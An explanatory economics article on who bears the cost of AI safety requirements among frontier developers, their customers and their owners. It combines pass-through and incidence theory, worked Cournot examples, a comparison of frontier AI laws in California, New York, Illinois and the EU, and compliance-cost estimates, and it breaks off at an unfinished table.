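# Who Bears the Cost of AI Safety Requirements When Developers Compete

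## How a cost is divided between buyers and sellers

AI safety requirements, or safety obligations, are legal duties on the companies that build AI models. A law may require a developer to test a model before release, document it, secure it against theft, monitor its use, report on it, or delay its release. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available.

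The developer initially pays for compliance because the law applies to it, but it can then recover part of the cost from its customers by raising prices. Economists call the final division of the loss between buyers and sellers the incidence of the cost. They developed the theory for taxes, starting in the nineteenth century, and much of it applies to other costs that a government imposes on sellers.

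Suppose a rule requires every developer to run a safety check on each unit of output it sells, and the check costs $1 a unit. The developers' owners may earn less, and customers may pay more or buy less. Rivals lose if the rule covers them but may gain if it does not. The cost may keep a start-up from entering the market, and the country that wrote the rule may lose activity to countries that did not. Employees can also bear part of the cost through lower wages. An old treatise, *Shifting and Incidence of Taxation*, calls the process of passing a cost on "shifting" and the result, where the cost finally falls, "incidence."

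### Pass-through and the kinds of cost

The pass-through rate is the amount a product's price rises for each £1 increase in the cost of producing one more unit. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a report for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, gives the example of a £10 product whose unit cost rises by £1. If the price rises to £11, customers pay the whole increase. If it stays at £10, sellers absorb the increase through lower margins. The price may also end up between the two or rise by more than the cost.

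Studies sometimes report a different measure, the pass-through elasticity, which compares percentage changes. In an example from RBB Economics, a cost rises from £100 to £101 and the price rises from £200 to £202. Both rise by 1%, so the elasticity is 1, but customers pay an extra £2 for an extra £1 of cost, which is a pass-through rate of 200% in money terms. "Full pass-through" can refer to either measure, so readers need to check which one a study means.

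The cost in the definition is marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, such as another million tokens of model output (the word fragments developers use to measure text). A monitoring system that screens every answer adds to marginal cost. An evaluation before release is a fixed cost because it costs the same whether the model then attracts a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost is also sunk once the developer cannot get the money back.

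In price theory, a firm that can choose its price weighs the revenue from extra sales against the cost of supplying them. A fixed cost changes neither, so the most profitable price stays the same and the owners bear the cost, at least while the same firms remain in the market.

In practice, the distinction between fixed and variable costs is not always clear. In the *Merchant Interchange Fee Umbrella Proceedings* (2024), a British case before the Competition Appeal Tribunal about the fees that shops pay on card transactions, an expert witness argued that pass-on probably depended on whether merchants treated the charge as fixed or variable when they set prices. One shop could therefore pass the charge on to its customers while another absorbed it. RBB Economics advises investigators to examine how each category of cost relates to prices instead of presuming it, and acknowledges that firms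 may sometimes pass on fixed costs.

### Who writes the cheque

The division of a tax between buyers and sellers does not depend on which of them the law requires to pay it. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, credit this most basic principle of incidence to the engineer Fleeming Jenkin (1871–72).

Take a product that sells for $10, and a new $1 charge. If the law bills the seller, suppose the price settles at $10.60: buyers pay $10.60 and sellers keep $9.60. Now let the law bill the buyer. Buyers care about their total outlay, and sellers care about what they keep. The only outcome that again matches the quantity buyers want with the quantity sellers offer is a posted price of $9.60, to which buyers add their $1. In symbols, if D is the quantity demanded at the buyers' price p, S the quantity supplied at the sellers' net price, and t the charge, both versions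 of the law lead to the same equation:

D(p) = S(p − t)

A legislature could require either the developer or the business that deploys the model to run a safety check on each use. Each side would end up in the same financial position either way, but only if prices can move freely and the check costs the same whoever runs it. If the developer can run the check for half as much, the choice matters a good deal because it changes the total cost to be divided.

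There is evidence that the party that pays for a mandate may not be the one that bears most of its cost. In *The Incidence of Mandated Employer-Provided Insurance*, Gruber and Krueger studied workers' compensation, the insurance against workplace injury that employers buy. Its cost is large in trades such as trucking and carpentry, and it varies between American states and within them over time. Gruber and Krueger used this variation to estimate who bore the cost. They found that employers had shifted most of the changes in cost to employees through lower wages, and that the estimated effect on employment was negative but statistically insignificant. Workers value this insurance, so it makes sense that they would accept lower wages in return. A developer's staff get no such benefit from a model evaluation, so the result is weak evidence about AI wages but better evidence for Jenkin's general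 point.

### Many small sellers

When sellers are too small to influence the price, the division depends on how readily each side changes its behaviour. The elasticity of demand, εD, is the percentage fall in the quantity buyers want when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, εS, is the percentage rise in the quantity sellers offer for the same price change. Write ρ for the pass-through rate. A small $1 charge raises the buyers' price by ρ and lowers what sellers keep by 1 − ρ. Purchases and sales must shrink by the same amount, so

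εD × ρ = εS × (1 − ρ)

and rearranging gives the competitive formula:

ρ = 1 / (1 + εD/εS)

If supply is twice as elastic as demand, ρ is two-thirds and buyers bear 67 cents of each dollar of cost. If demand is twice as elastic as supply, they bear 33 cents.

The side with fewer alternatives bears more of the cost. Customers who can easily switch to another product, or do without, leave when the price rises, so sellers must absorb the cost to keep them. Sellers who can easily move their capital and staff into another business do so when returns fall, and the remaining buyers must pay enough to maintain supply.

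*Marshallian Cross Diagrams and Their Uses before Alfred Marshall* (Humphrey, 1992) sets out the limiting cases in Jenkin's work. Buyers bear the whole cost if they want the same quantity at any price, or if sellers will supply any quantity at one fixed price. Sellers bear the whole cost if their output cannot change, or if the smallest price rise would drive every buyer away. Humphrey notes that Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, had drawn much of this in 1838, and that Jenkin had not seen it.

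Under the competitive formula, owners also bear more of a new cost at first, and customers bear more later. A developer that has already bought its chips can do little but run them, so its supply is inflexible this year. Its supply is more flexible over five years because it can decline to buy the next batch.

### Sellers with market power

In a market with a few large developers, each can affect the price, so competition is not perfect. Weyl and Fabinger extended the theory to such markets with a single number, θ, which measures how far the sellers are from perfect competition. It is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly. In the standard Cournot model, n equal firms each choose a quantity, taking their rivals' quantities as given, and θ equals 1/n.

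For a small charge of $1 a unit, customers lose ρ on each unit they buy. Producers together lose 1 − (1 − θ)ρ on each unit they sell. The burden ratio, consumers to producers, is then

ρ / (1 − (1 − θ)ρ)

With θ = 0 this becomes ρ/(1 − ρ), the ordinary split of a dollar. With θ = 1 it becomes ρ, because a monopolist loses the full dollar on every unit and customers lose ρ on top of that.

A monopolist has already set the price that earns it the most profit, and a small change from that price barely affects its profit. If it then faces a small additional cost, raising the price earns it more on each unit sold but loses it nearly as much through lower sales. The price increase is still worthwhile, but it recovers almost none of the loss.

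The losses to buyers and sellers add up to 1 + θρ, more than the dollar that caused them. This is because a firm with market power already charges more than its marginal cost. Each lost sale was therefore worth more to the buyer than it cost to make, and that difference is lost without anyone else gaining it.

Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in a comment also titled *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, corrected formulas in Weyl and Fabinger's work. Those formulas were based on a different thought experiment, in which an outside quantity of the product enters the market. The correction changes results about competition and price discrimination, but the burden ratio does not depend on those formulas.

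### Four firms and a shared dollar

In this hypothetical example, four identical developers sell the same service. Demand is linear, with the price in dollars given by P = 25 − Q, where Q is total sales in millions of units. Each firm has a constant marginal cost c, which starts at $5.

A firm that sells a little more earns the margin, 25 − Q − c, on the extra unit. It also pushes the price down on the q units it already sells, which costs it q. It stops expanding where the two are equal:

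25 − Q − c = q

The firms are identical, so Q = 4q. Substituting gives

q = (25 − c)/5, and P = 25 − 4(25 − c)/5 = 5 + 0.8c

If marginal cost rises by $1 for all four firms, the price rises by $0.80. For a monopolist facing the same demand, Q = q, and the same steps give P = 12.5 + 0.5c, so the price rises by $0.50. The table shows both markets before and after a safety check adds $1 to marginal cost. Customers' surplus is the most that customers would have paid for what they bought, minus what they paid.

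| | Four firms, before | Four firms, after | Monopolist, before | Monopolist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | $5.00 | $6.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Price | $9.00 | $9.80 | $15.00 | $15.50 |
| Units sold (millions) | 16.0 | 15.2 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Total profit (millions) | $64.00 | $57.76 | $100.00 | $90.25 |
| Customers' surplus (millions) | $128.00 | $115.52 | $50.00 | $45.13 |

In the four-firm market, customers lose $12.48 million and producers lose $6.24 million. Average sales are 15.6 million units, so customers lose $0.80 a unit and producers lose $0.40. The burden ratio matches this split. With θ = 1/4 and ρ = 0.8, producers lose 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4, and customers bear twice as much as producers.

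About 20 cents of the producers' 40 cents comes from the narrower margin, which falls from $4.00 to $3.80. The other 20 cents is lost profit on the 0.8 million units that customers no longer buy. The change in price reflects only the narrower margin, which is half of the producers' loss.

The monopolist loses $1.00 a unit and its customers lose $0.50. Those customers lose less from the new cost than the four firms' customers do, but they still pay $15.50 for something the four firms sell at $9.80. Incidence measures only who loses from a new cost, so customers can bear little of that cost and still pay a high price.

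In this example, all four firms face the one-dollar cost. A cost that only some of them faced would raise the price less and shift sales to the others.

### Why the shape of demand matters

The 80 cents and the 50 cents both depend on the simplifying assumption that demand is a straight line. Under perfect competition, the split depends only on how steep the demand and supply curves are. When sellers have market power, it also depends on the curvature of demand, meaning whether customers become more or less sensitive to price as it rises.

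RBB Economics explains how the shape of demand affects pass-through by considering a monopolist, which loses some sales when it raises its price to pass on a cost. If demand falls faster and faster as the price rises (concave demand), each further increase loses more sales than the last, so the firm passes on less of the cost. If the price-sensitive customers leave first and those who stay hardly react to further increases (convex demand), the firm can pass on more.

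Ritz (2019), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, gives a formula that covers these cases. With constant marginal cost it reduces to

ρ = 1 / (1 + θ(1 − ξ))

where ξ measures curvature. It is 0 for a straight line, negative for concave demand and positive for convex demand. Putting four shapes of demand into this formula and the burden ratio gives the losses per unit for each $1 of a small shared cost:

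| Shape of demand | Four firms: price rise | Four firms: producers' loss | Monopolist: price rise | Monopolist: its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave (ξ = −1) | $0.67 | $0.50 | $0.33 | $1.00 |
| Straight line (ξ = 0) | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Exponential (ξ = 1) | $1.00 | $0.25 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Constant elasticity of 2 (ξ = 1.5) | $1.14 | $0.14 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

With exponential demand, each $1 increase in price reduces sales by the same percentage. With a constant elasticity of 2, each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 2%. The cost, the number of firms and their technology are the same in every row, yet the monopolist's price increase ranges from 33 cents to $2 depending on the demand curve.

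Economists find the curvature of demand hard to estimate, but Weyl and Fabinger think the profession is too pessimistic about this. They suggest inferring it from how much different customers value the product. A niche product that some people value enormously and others hardly at all tends to have convex demand and high pass-through. If a utilitarian product saves everyone a similar sum, buyers value it about equally, so demand collapses once the price passes that value, and pass-through is lower. An AI model could be either kind of product. A tool that saves every call centre the same few cents a call resembles the utilitarian product. A general assistant that is worth thousands of dollars a month to some users and almost nothing to others is closer to the niche one.

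### Two common errors

Firms can lose profit even when the pass-through rate is high, though people often infer that they lose nothing. When its cost per unit rises by a dollar, the monopolist with exponential demand raises its price by a dollar, so its margin on each unit stays the same. It still loses a dollar of profit for every unit it sells, entirely because some customers stop buying. If demand instead has a constant elasticity of 2, its margin widens, but its loss per unit sold is the same.

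Full pass-through leaves firms unharmed under perfect competition with constant marginal cost, because they had no profit above their costs to lose. RBB Economics note that a cost increase across a whole industry can even raise profits when demand is very convex, because it pushes rivals towards the higher price they would have liked to charge all along. In the Cournot model with four equal firms, the burden ratio implies that profits rise only if the price rises by more than $1.33 for each dollar of added cost. None of the shapes in the table produces a price rise that large.

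A high profit margin does not mean that a firm will absorb a new cost. The firm may be able to afford it, but if it wants more profit, it will adjust its price to the new cost like any other firm. Ritz shows that a monopolist with constant marginal cost has a pass-through rate of 1/(2 − ξ), which depends only on ξ, the curvature of demand. If demand has a constant elasticity of 2, the monopolist keeps half its price as margin and still raises its price by twice the added cost.

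In some models, though, pass-through does rise with competition. In the linear Cournot model, it goes from 50% under monopoly towards 100% as the number of firms grows. *Pass-through with Price Dispersion* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Customers in it compare only some of the sellers, so firms compete for some sales and make others to captive customers. Firms pass on cost increases where they face stiff competition and absorb them where their customers are captive. In the model's simplest version, each customer wants a single unit, and a captive customer may already be paying close to the most it is worth to them, so firms have little room to raise the price when costs rise.

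Ritz finds, though, that the ranking can flip when marginal cost rises with output. His example assumes linear demand with an elasticity of 2. Let η be the percentage rise in marginal cost when output grows by 1%. At η = 0, competitive firms pass on 100% of a cost and a monopolist passes on 50%. At η = 1, both pass on a third. At η = 2, by his formula, competitive firms pass on 20% and a monopolist 25%. Competitive markets produce more, so when a cost cuts their output, the resulting fall in marginal cost offsets more of it. If firms are already at full capacity, pass-through tends to zero whatever the market structure, because output does not change and so the price does not either. A developer that rations access because it has run out of chips is close to this case.

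So a high margin by itself is poor evidence of who will pay. Empirical studies have not settled the question either. RBB Economics reviewed the literature and found few informative studies of how pass-through varies with competition.

Another argument that firms absorb costs is based on their pricing habits. Firms that stick to certain price points, such as those ending in 9, often keep a price the same when their costs rise slightly, and litigants have used this to claim that pass-through in such industries must be low. *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (2026) proves that, in a simple but general framework, these constraints leave expected pass-through unchanged. Most small cost increases don't change the price, but occasionally one leads the firm to raise it by much more than the cost increase, and on average the two effects cancel. A monthly AI subscription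 staying at the same round price for two years therefore doesn't prove that customers won't bear the next cost increase.

### Where a safety duty differs from a tax

The formulas describe a per-unit tax, but a safety obligation differs from a tax in ways that change the total gains and losses. One difference is that it raises no revenue. In the four-firm example, a tax of $1 per unit would raise $15.2 million for the government. Customers and producers would together lose $18.72 million, so the country would be $3.52 million worse off. A safety check costing $1 per unit would cause the same private losses, but the $15.2 million would be spent on engineers, outside testers and computing time.

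Some of that spending is income for someone else. *The Pass-through of Retail Crime* (2024) applies the same burden ratio to shops whose costs rise because of crime. Even if all of the extra cost becomes income for other businesses, such as security firms, the higher prices still create an excess burden where shops have market power. And an engineer who spends a month on AI compliance can't do other work that month, so most of the money pays for resources that the duty uses up. In return, the country faces less risk, and much of that benefit goes to people who neither build nor buy the model. The burden ratio leaves out this benefit, so it isn't enough to judge whether the rule is worth having.

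The duty may also make the product better. Suppose the $1 check makes the service worth 30 cents more per unit to every customer. By Jenkin's principle, a uniform 30-cent rise in what buyers will pay works like a 30-cent cut in cost, so the net burden is 70 cents. In the four-firm example, the price rises by $0.86 instead of $0.80, but customers are only $0.56 worse off after counting the improvement, and producers lose $0.28. A researcher who saw only the price would conclude that the improved product had hurt customers more. If the check were worth more than a dollar to customers, both sides would gain. Developers might still not have introduced it already if customers cannot tell a safer model from a less safe one before they buy.

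Many safety costs do not rise with the number of units sold. *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition* (Adachi and Fabinger, 2018) extends the theory to taxes on the value of sales, other kinds of market regulation, and firms that differ from one another. A tax on the value of sales is a better model than a per-unit tax for a duty whose cost grows with a developer's revenue. An evaluation before release resembles a per-unit tax even less. If it costs $10 million, it adds nothing to the cost of the next million tokens, so in theory the developer has no reason to raise its price because of it. The owners bear the $10 million, and customers pay more only if the expense drives a competitor out of the market or keeps one from entering.

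## What AI safety rules require and what they cost

Who pays for AI safety depends on what the laws make developers do, because costs that grow with sales tend to raise prices, while one-off costs fall mostly on developers' owners. As of December 2026, frontier AI laws are in force in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All four mainly require written plans, tests and reports, which cost about the same however much a developer sells.

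### The laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a short report with each new model, covering its intended uses among other things. They must also tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

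The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other topics, how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months.

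Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but complained that its broad obligations lacked detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments she later signed aligned the law with California's. The New York law's final cost is still uncertain because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

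Illinois followed in July 2026. One large difference from the other two states is that, from 2028, Illinois will make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

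The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

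| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ for the heavier duties |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
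| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also compares the state laws. He thinks regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would make the three-state approach federal, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

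### What the laws add to existing practice

A law costs a developer only what it adds to the work the developer would have done anyway. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, though some of their reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also says that much of the law codifies what big companies already claim to do. For those companies, the new costs are mainly standardised reporting and the legal risk of breaking a promise. The law costs more for a developer without a framework, which has to build one.

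For the same reason, three similar state laws cost much less than three times what one costs. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin. The audits may be expensive at first because few firms have both the required AI safety expertise and formal auditing experience.

The state laws also let developers determine much of their own burden. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. SB 53 does not specify which filters a model must have or how long testing must last. But it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework promises a filter must run it. The developer can drop the promise, but it must publish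 the change and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore have some reason to promise less, because promising more makes compliance more expensive.

Other safety measures are voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, but providers don't have to sign it. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 created a voluntary review process for new frontier models. Developers sometimes go further on their own, and their choices give some idea, though an imperfect one, of what a similar legal duty might cost. A company acting voluntarily can choose a convenient time and stop when it likes, which it couldn't do under a legal duty.

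### Four kinds of cost

Frameworks, audits and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are mostly fixed costs. Some recur every year, like the Illinois audit, and others with each model, like the report that accompanies a release. Costs that recur with each model may lead a developer to release fewer models.

Illinois will also charge large developers a "pro rata" share of what it spends on administering the law. The fee is a fixed cost for each developer if the state divides the total equally, but works more like a small tax on sales if the state divides it by revenue.

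Monitoring and filtering add to marginal cost. A developer might run a second, smaller model that reads every request and answer and blocks help with building a weapon. If a million tokens of output cost $2.00 to produce and the second model adds 10 cents, the cost of serving each customer rises by 5%. Employees who review suspicious conversations also add to marginal cost if their workload grows with use.

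Delay can set a developer back against its competitors even when it spends nothing extra. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains that the company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He considers six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. No law required this delay, or the 14 days that Anthropic will wait, as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

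The cost of delaying a model depends on whether its successor is delayed too. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a week for 40 weeks, until its successor replaced it, but its release is delayed by six weeks. If the successor is also six weeks late, the developer still collects the full $4 billion, but the wait costs about $46 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. If the successor arrives on its original date, the developer loses six weeks of extra sales, or $600 million. It loses more if customers switch to a rival during the delay and never return.

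The length of a delay can also overstate how much progress it holds back. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research while pretraining is delayed. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Their estimate concerns capabilities, not Anthropic's sales, but it suggests that a six-week delay need not shorten Anthropic's technical lead by six weeks.

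Anthropic's accounts will not show all of these costs separately. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety. Their salaries may stay the same, but Anthropic gives up whatever they would have achieved in their old jobs.

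The fourth kind of cost is lost capability. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so customers still got a large improvement, but a smaller one than Moonshot could have given them.

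Moonshot had a good reason to change the model itself instead of relying on a filter. It later released the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without Moonshot's filters. But the skills that help an attacker break into a network also help a security team find its weaknesses, so some of the customers hurt by the change are security teams.

Price changes can be misleading here too, as they were for the improved product in the four-firm example. If a safety measure instead makes the service worth 30 cents less per unit to every customer, the price falls from $9.00 to $8.94. Customers pay 6 cents less for a unit worth 30 cents less to them, so they are 24 cents worse off per unit.

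A single safeguard, such as a filter, can have both a fixed cost to build and a marginal cost to run. Customers also lose some capability when the filter wrongly refuses a harmless request.

The laws described above impose mainly fixed costs, so in theory developers' owners bear most of what the laws add. The other kinds of cost come largely from developers' own frameworks and voluntary decisions. Future laws could also impose some delay costs. Amodei proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI-driven AI research and a slower pace at the frontier.

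### How analysts have estimated compliance costs

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from the non-profit organisation The Future Society, estimated that compliance would add between 0.07% and 1.34% to the investment needed to build a general-purpose model. The estimate applies to a strict draft from the European Parliament, known as Article 28b, rather than the text that later became law.

The estimate had three parts. For internal testing, the analysts assumed that a developer would need five more people for three months, at San Francisco salaries, which came to €362,500. They lengthened the work by a third for each tenfold increase in training computation. They based the price of outside testing on expert interviews and costs in other regulated industries, and allowed for a model failing its first evaluation. Finally, they added €360,000 for documentation and quality management, based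 largely on figures from the European Commission. Adding up the parts gives these totals:

| Training computation | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but compliance costs rise by only about 70%, so compliance costs fall quickly as a percentage of investment. A fixed duty is therefore a heavier burden on developers of smaller models, unless a threshold exempts them.

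The percentages also depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, arguing that raising the money to buy them is the real obstacle for developers. But a developer can use its chips for more than one model. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. €1.4 million would be about 1.5% of that, some twenty times the published share.

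Even 1.5% is small, but the memo counted only work beyond what developers already did, and it left out most of the potentially expensive items, including delay, lost capability and the monitoring of each request. The Future Society called compliance costs negligible and recommended stricter rules. Its figures support that conclusion for paperwork and limited testing, but give little indication of what a rule that postponed a release would cost.

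Official estimates of paperwork also have problems. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined California's estimates for new rules under its consumer privacy law. One rule requires businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. After speaking to people in industry, the state's economists estimated that this would take each business 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour.

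Rinehart then asked three AI systems to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours for the first year, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250, a range that includes the official figure. For later years, all three gave higher numbers than the official estimate of 18 to 36 hours. Rinehart concludes that governments may systematically underestimate these costs.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The systems' estimates were not based on observations of businesses doing the work, and the systems were trained on much of the same public text, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent surveys. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and presents the exercise as a first test. He also cites a US Government Accountability Office review that found large errors in official estimates, including one that was as much as $270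 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

Another of his examples is closer to the duties of frontier developers. The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from companies with very advanced models or large computing clusters. It estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies, the most it expected. Trade groups called the estimate far too low. The AI systems' estimates for the first year were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

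Even 1,140 hours would cost only about $115,000 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers. The disagreement over hours matters much more for a rule that covers many ordinary businesses. California's privacy law covers 52,326 of them, so if every one had to do a risk assessment, each extra hour per assessment would add about $3 million to the total. A frontier law covers only a handful of developers, and a fourfold error in their paperwork hours would hardly affect them.

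Changing a product can cost far more than documenting it. The Institute for Law & AI paper cites estimates that quality requirements add 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel in nuclear power plants. AI developers may never face comparable costs, but the example shows why the cost of a strict safety standard cannot be estimated from reporting hours alone.

### Safety costs as a share of revenue

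Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which drew on a securities filing. To give a sense of scale, the table adds hypothetical costs to those results. The amounts are illustrative, not estimates of what Anthropic spends, and they come on top of the safety spending already in its accounts.

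| Assumed extra cost in one quarter | Amount | Share of revenue | Operating loss would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: paperwork and evaluations for one model | $1.5 million | 0.01% | $568.5 million |
| Fixed: stronger security and more testing staff | $100 million | 0.6% | $667 million |
| Marginal: monitoring, at 2 cents per dollar of sales | $340 million | 2.0% | $907 million |
| Delay: six weeks without $100 million of extra weekly sales | $600 million | 3.5% | $1,167 million |
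| Lost capability: 1% of sales lost to other products | $170 million | 1.0% | $737 million |

The cost in the first row is close to The Future Society's highest figure and would barely affect Anthropic's finances. The delay would roughly double Anthropic's operating loss, assuming the company saved nothing on running costs. The delay estimate is also the most uncertain, because the cost could fall to the $46 million in the earlier example if the successor model were late too.

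Revenue varies widely between developers. A developer at the American threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would earn $125 million a quarter. A $100 million security programme would cost 80% of that quarterly revenue, though a smaller developer might manage with a cheaper one.

The largest fine for one violation in New York or Illinois is $3 million, which Anthropic takes in about every 23 minutes at its third-quarter rate. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion if Anthropic took in $17 billion every quarter. A developer that cared only about money might find it cheaper to pay an American fine than to run an expensive safety programme, though it would also have to consider repeat violations, its reputation, and customers who expect it to obey the law.

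### Compliance work that AI can do

AI may reduce some of these costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will increasingly be able to test other models, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports, train staff and correspond with regulators. Compliance staff already use AI tools for parts of their work. If AI can do an evaluation for a few thousand dollars instead of a few hundred thousand, a legislature can require the same level of safety at lower cost.

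The paper proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. The paper's sample law would restrict the export of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and be available to every regulated firm on fair terms. The numbers are placeholders, but a law with conditions like these could limit costs for small developers as well as large ones.

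A trigger could also leave the public unprotected if AI becomes able to help someone build a pathogen before it can reliably test for that ability, because the rule would not yet apply. The paper acknowledges this risk. The case for a trigger therefore depends on whether a legislature is more worried about acting too early or too late. The paper also says that a trigger that accurately predicts firms' savings will likely be hard to write. For example, a test might cost $10,000, but a firm could spend much more preparing for it and dealing with mistakes.

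Most of the work on the paper's list is a fixed cost, so automating it would mainly benefit developers' owners and firms that could not otherwise afford to enter the market. Automation could also shorten delays when a developer is waiting for test results or for engineers to improve its security.

Automation cannot shorten a wait that a rule sets in advance. The paper's example is a law that makes developers hold back the weights of their most advanced models for six months. Even if an AI system did all the paperwork on the first day, the developer would still have to wait six months. Some tests also need human participants, and data centres need physical guards. If a developer makes a model worse at hacking, automation may help preserve more of the model's other useful knowledge, but customers who wanted the hacking skills will still have to do without them.

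## Costs that one firm bears alone and costs that all firms share

Several of the safety costs described so far came from one developer's decision. Anthropic delayed its training run and Moonshot removed hacking material from its model, but their rivals did not have to do the same. A law could impose similar costs on every developer, which would change who bears them.

An own cost falls on only one firm, while a shared cost falls on all competing firms. Many rules fall between the two, since their coverage, the share of competing firms or products they apply to, may leave out small firms, foreign firms or certain kinds of product. In oil refining, economists have found that buyers pay almost none of an own cost and almost all of a shared one.

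### One firm, three firms or all four

The four developers from the earlier example show how this can happen. Demand is still P = 25 − Q, and each firm starts with a marginal cost of $5. Their costs may now differ, so write cᵢ for the marginal cost of firm i and qᵢ for its sales in millions. As before, each firm expands until its margin in dollars equals its sales in millions:

P − cᵢ = qᵢ

Adding this up over the four firms gives 4P − C = Q, where C is the sum of their marginal costs. Since Q = 25 − P,

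5P = 25 + C, so P = 5 + C/5

At first C is $20 and the price is $9. Each $1 that a safety check adds to any one firm's marginal cost raises C by $1 and the price by $0.20.

| Firms that bear the $1 | Price rise | Covered firm's loss per unit | Exempt firm's gain per unit | Covered firm's profit (millions) | Exempt firm's profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
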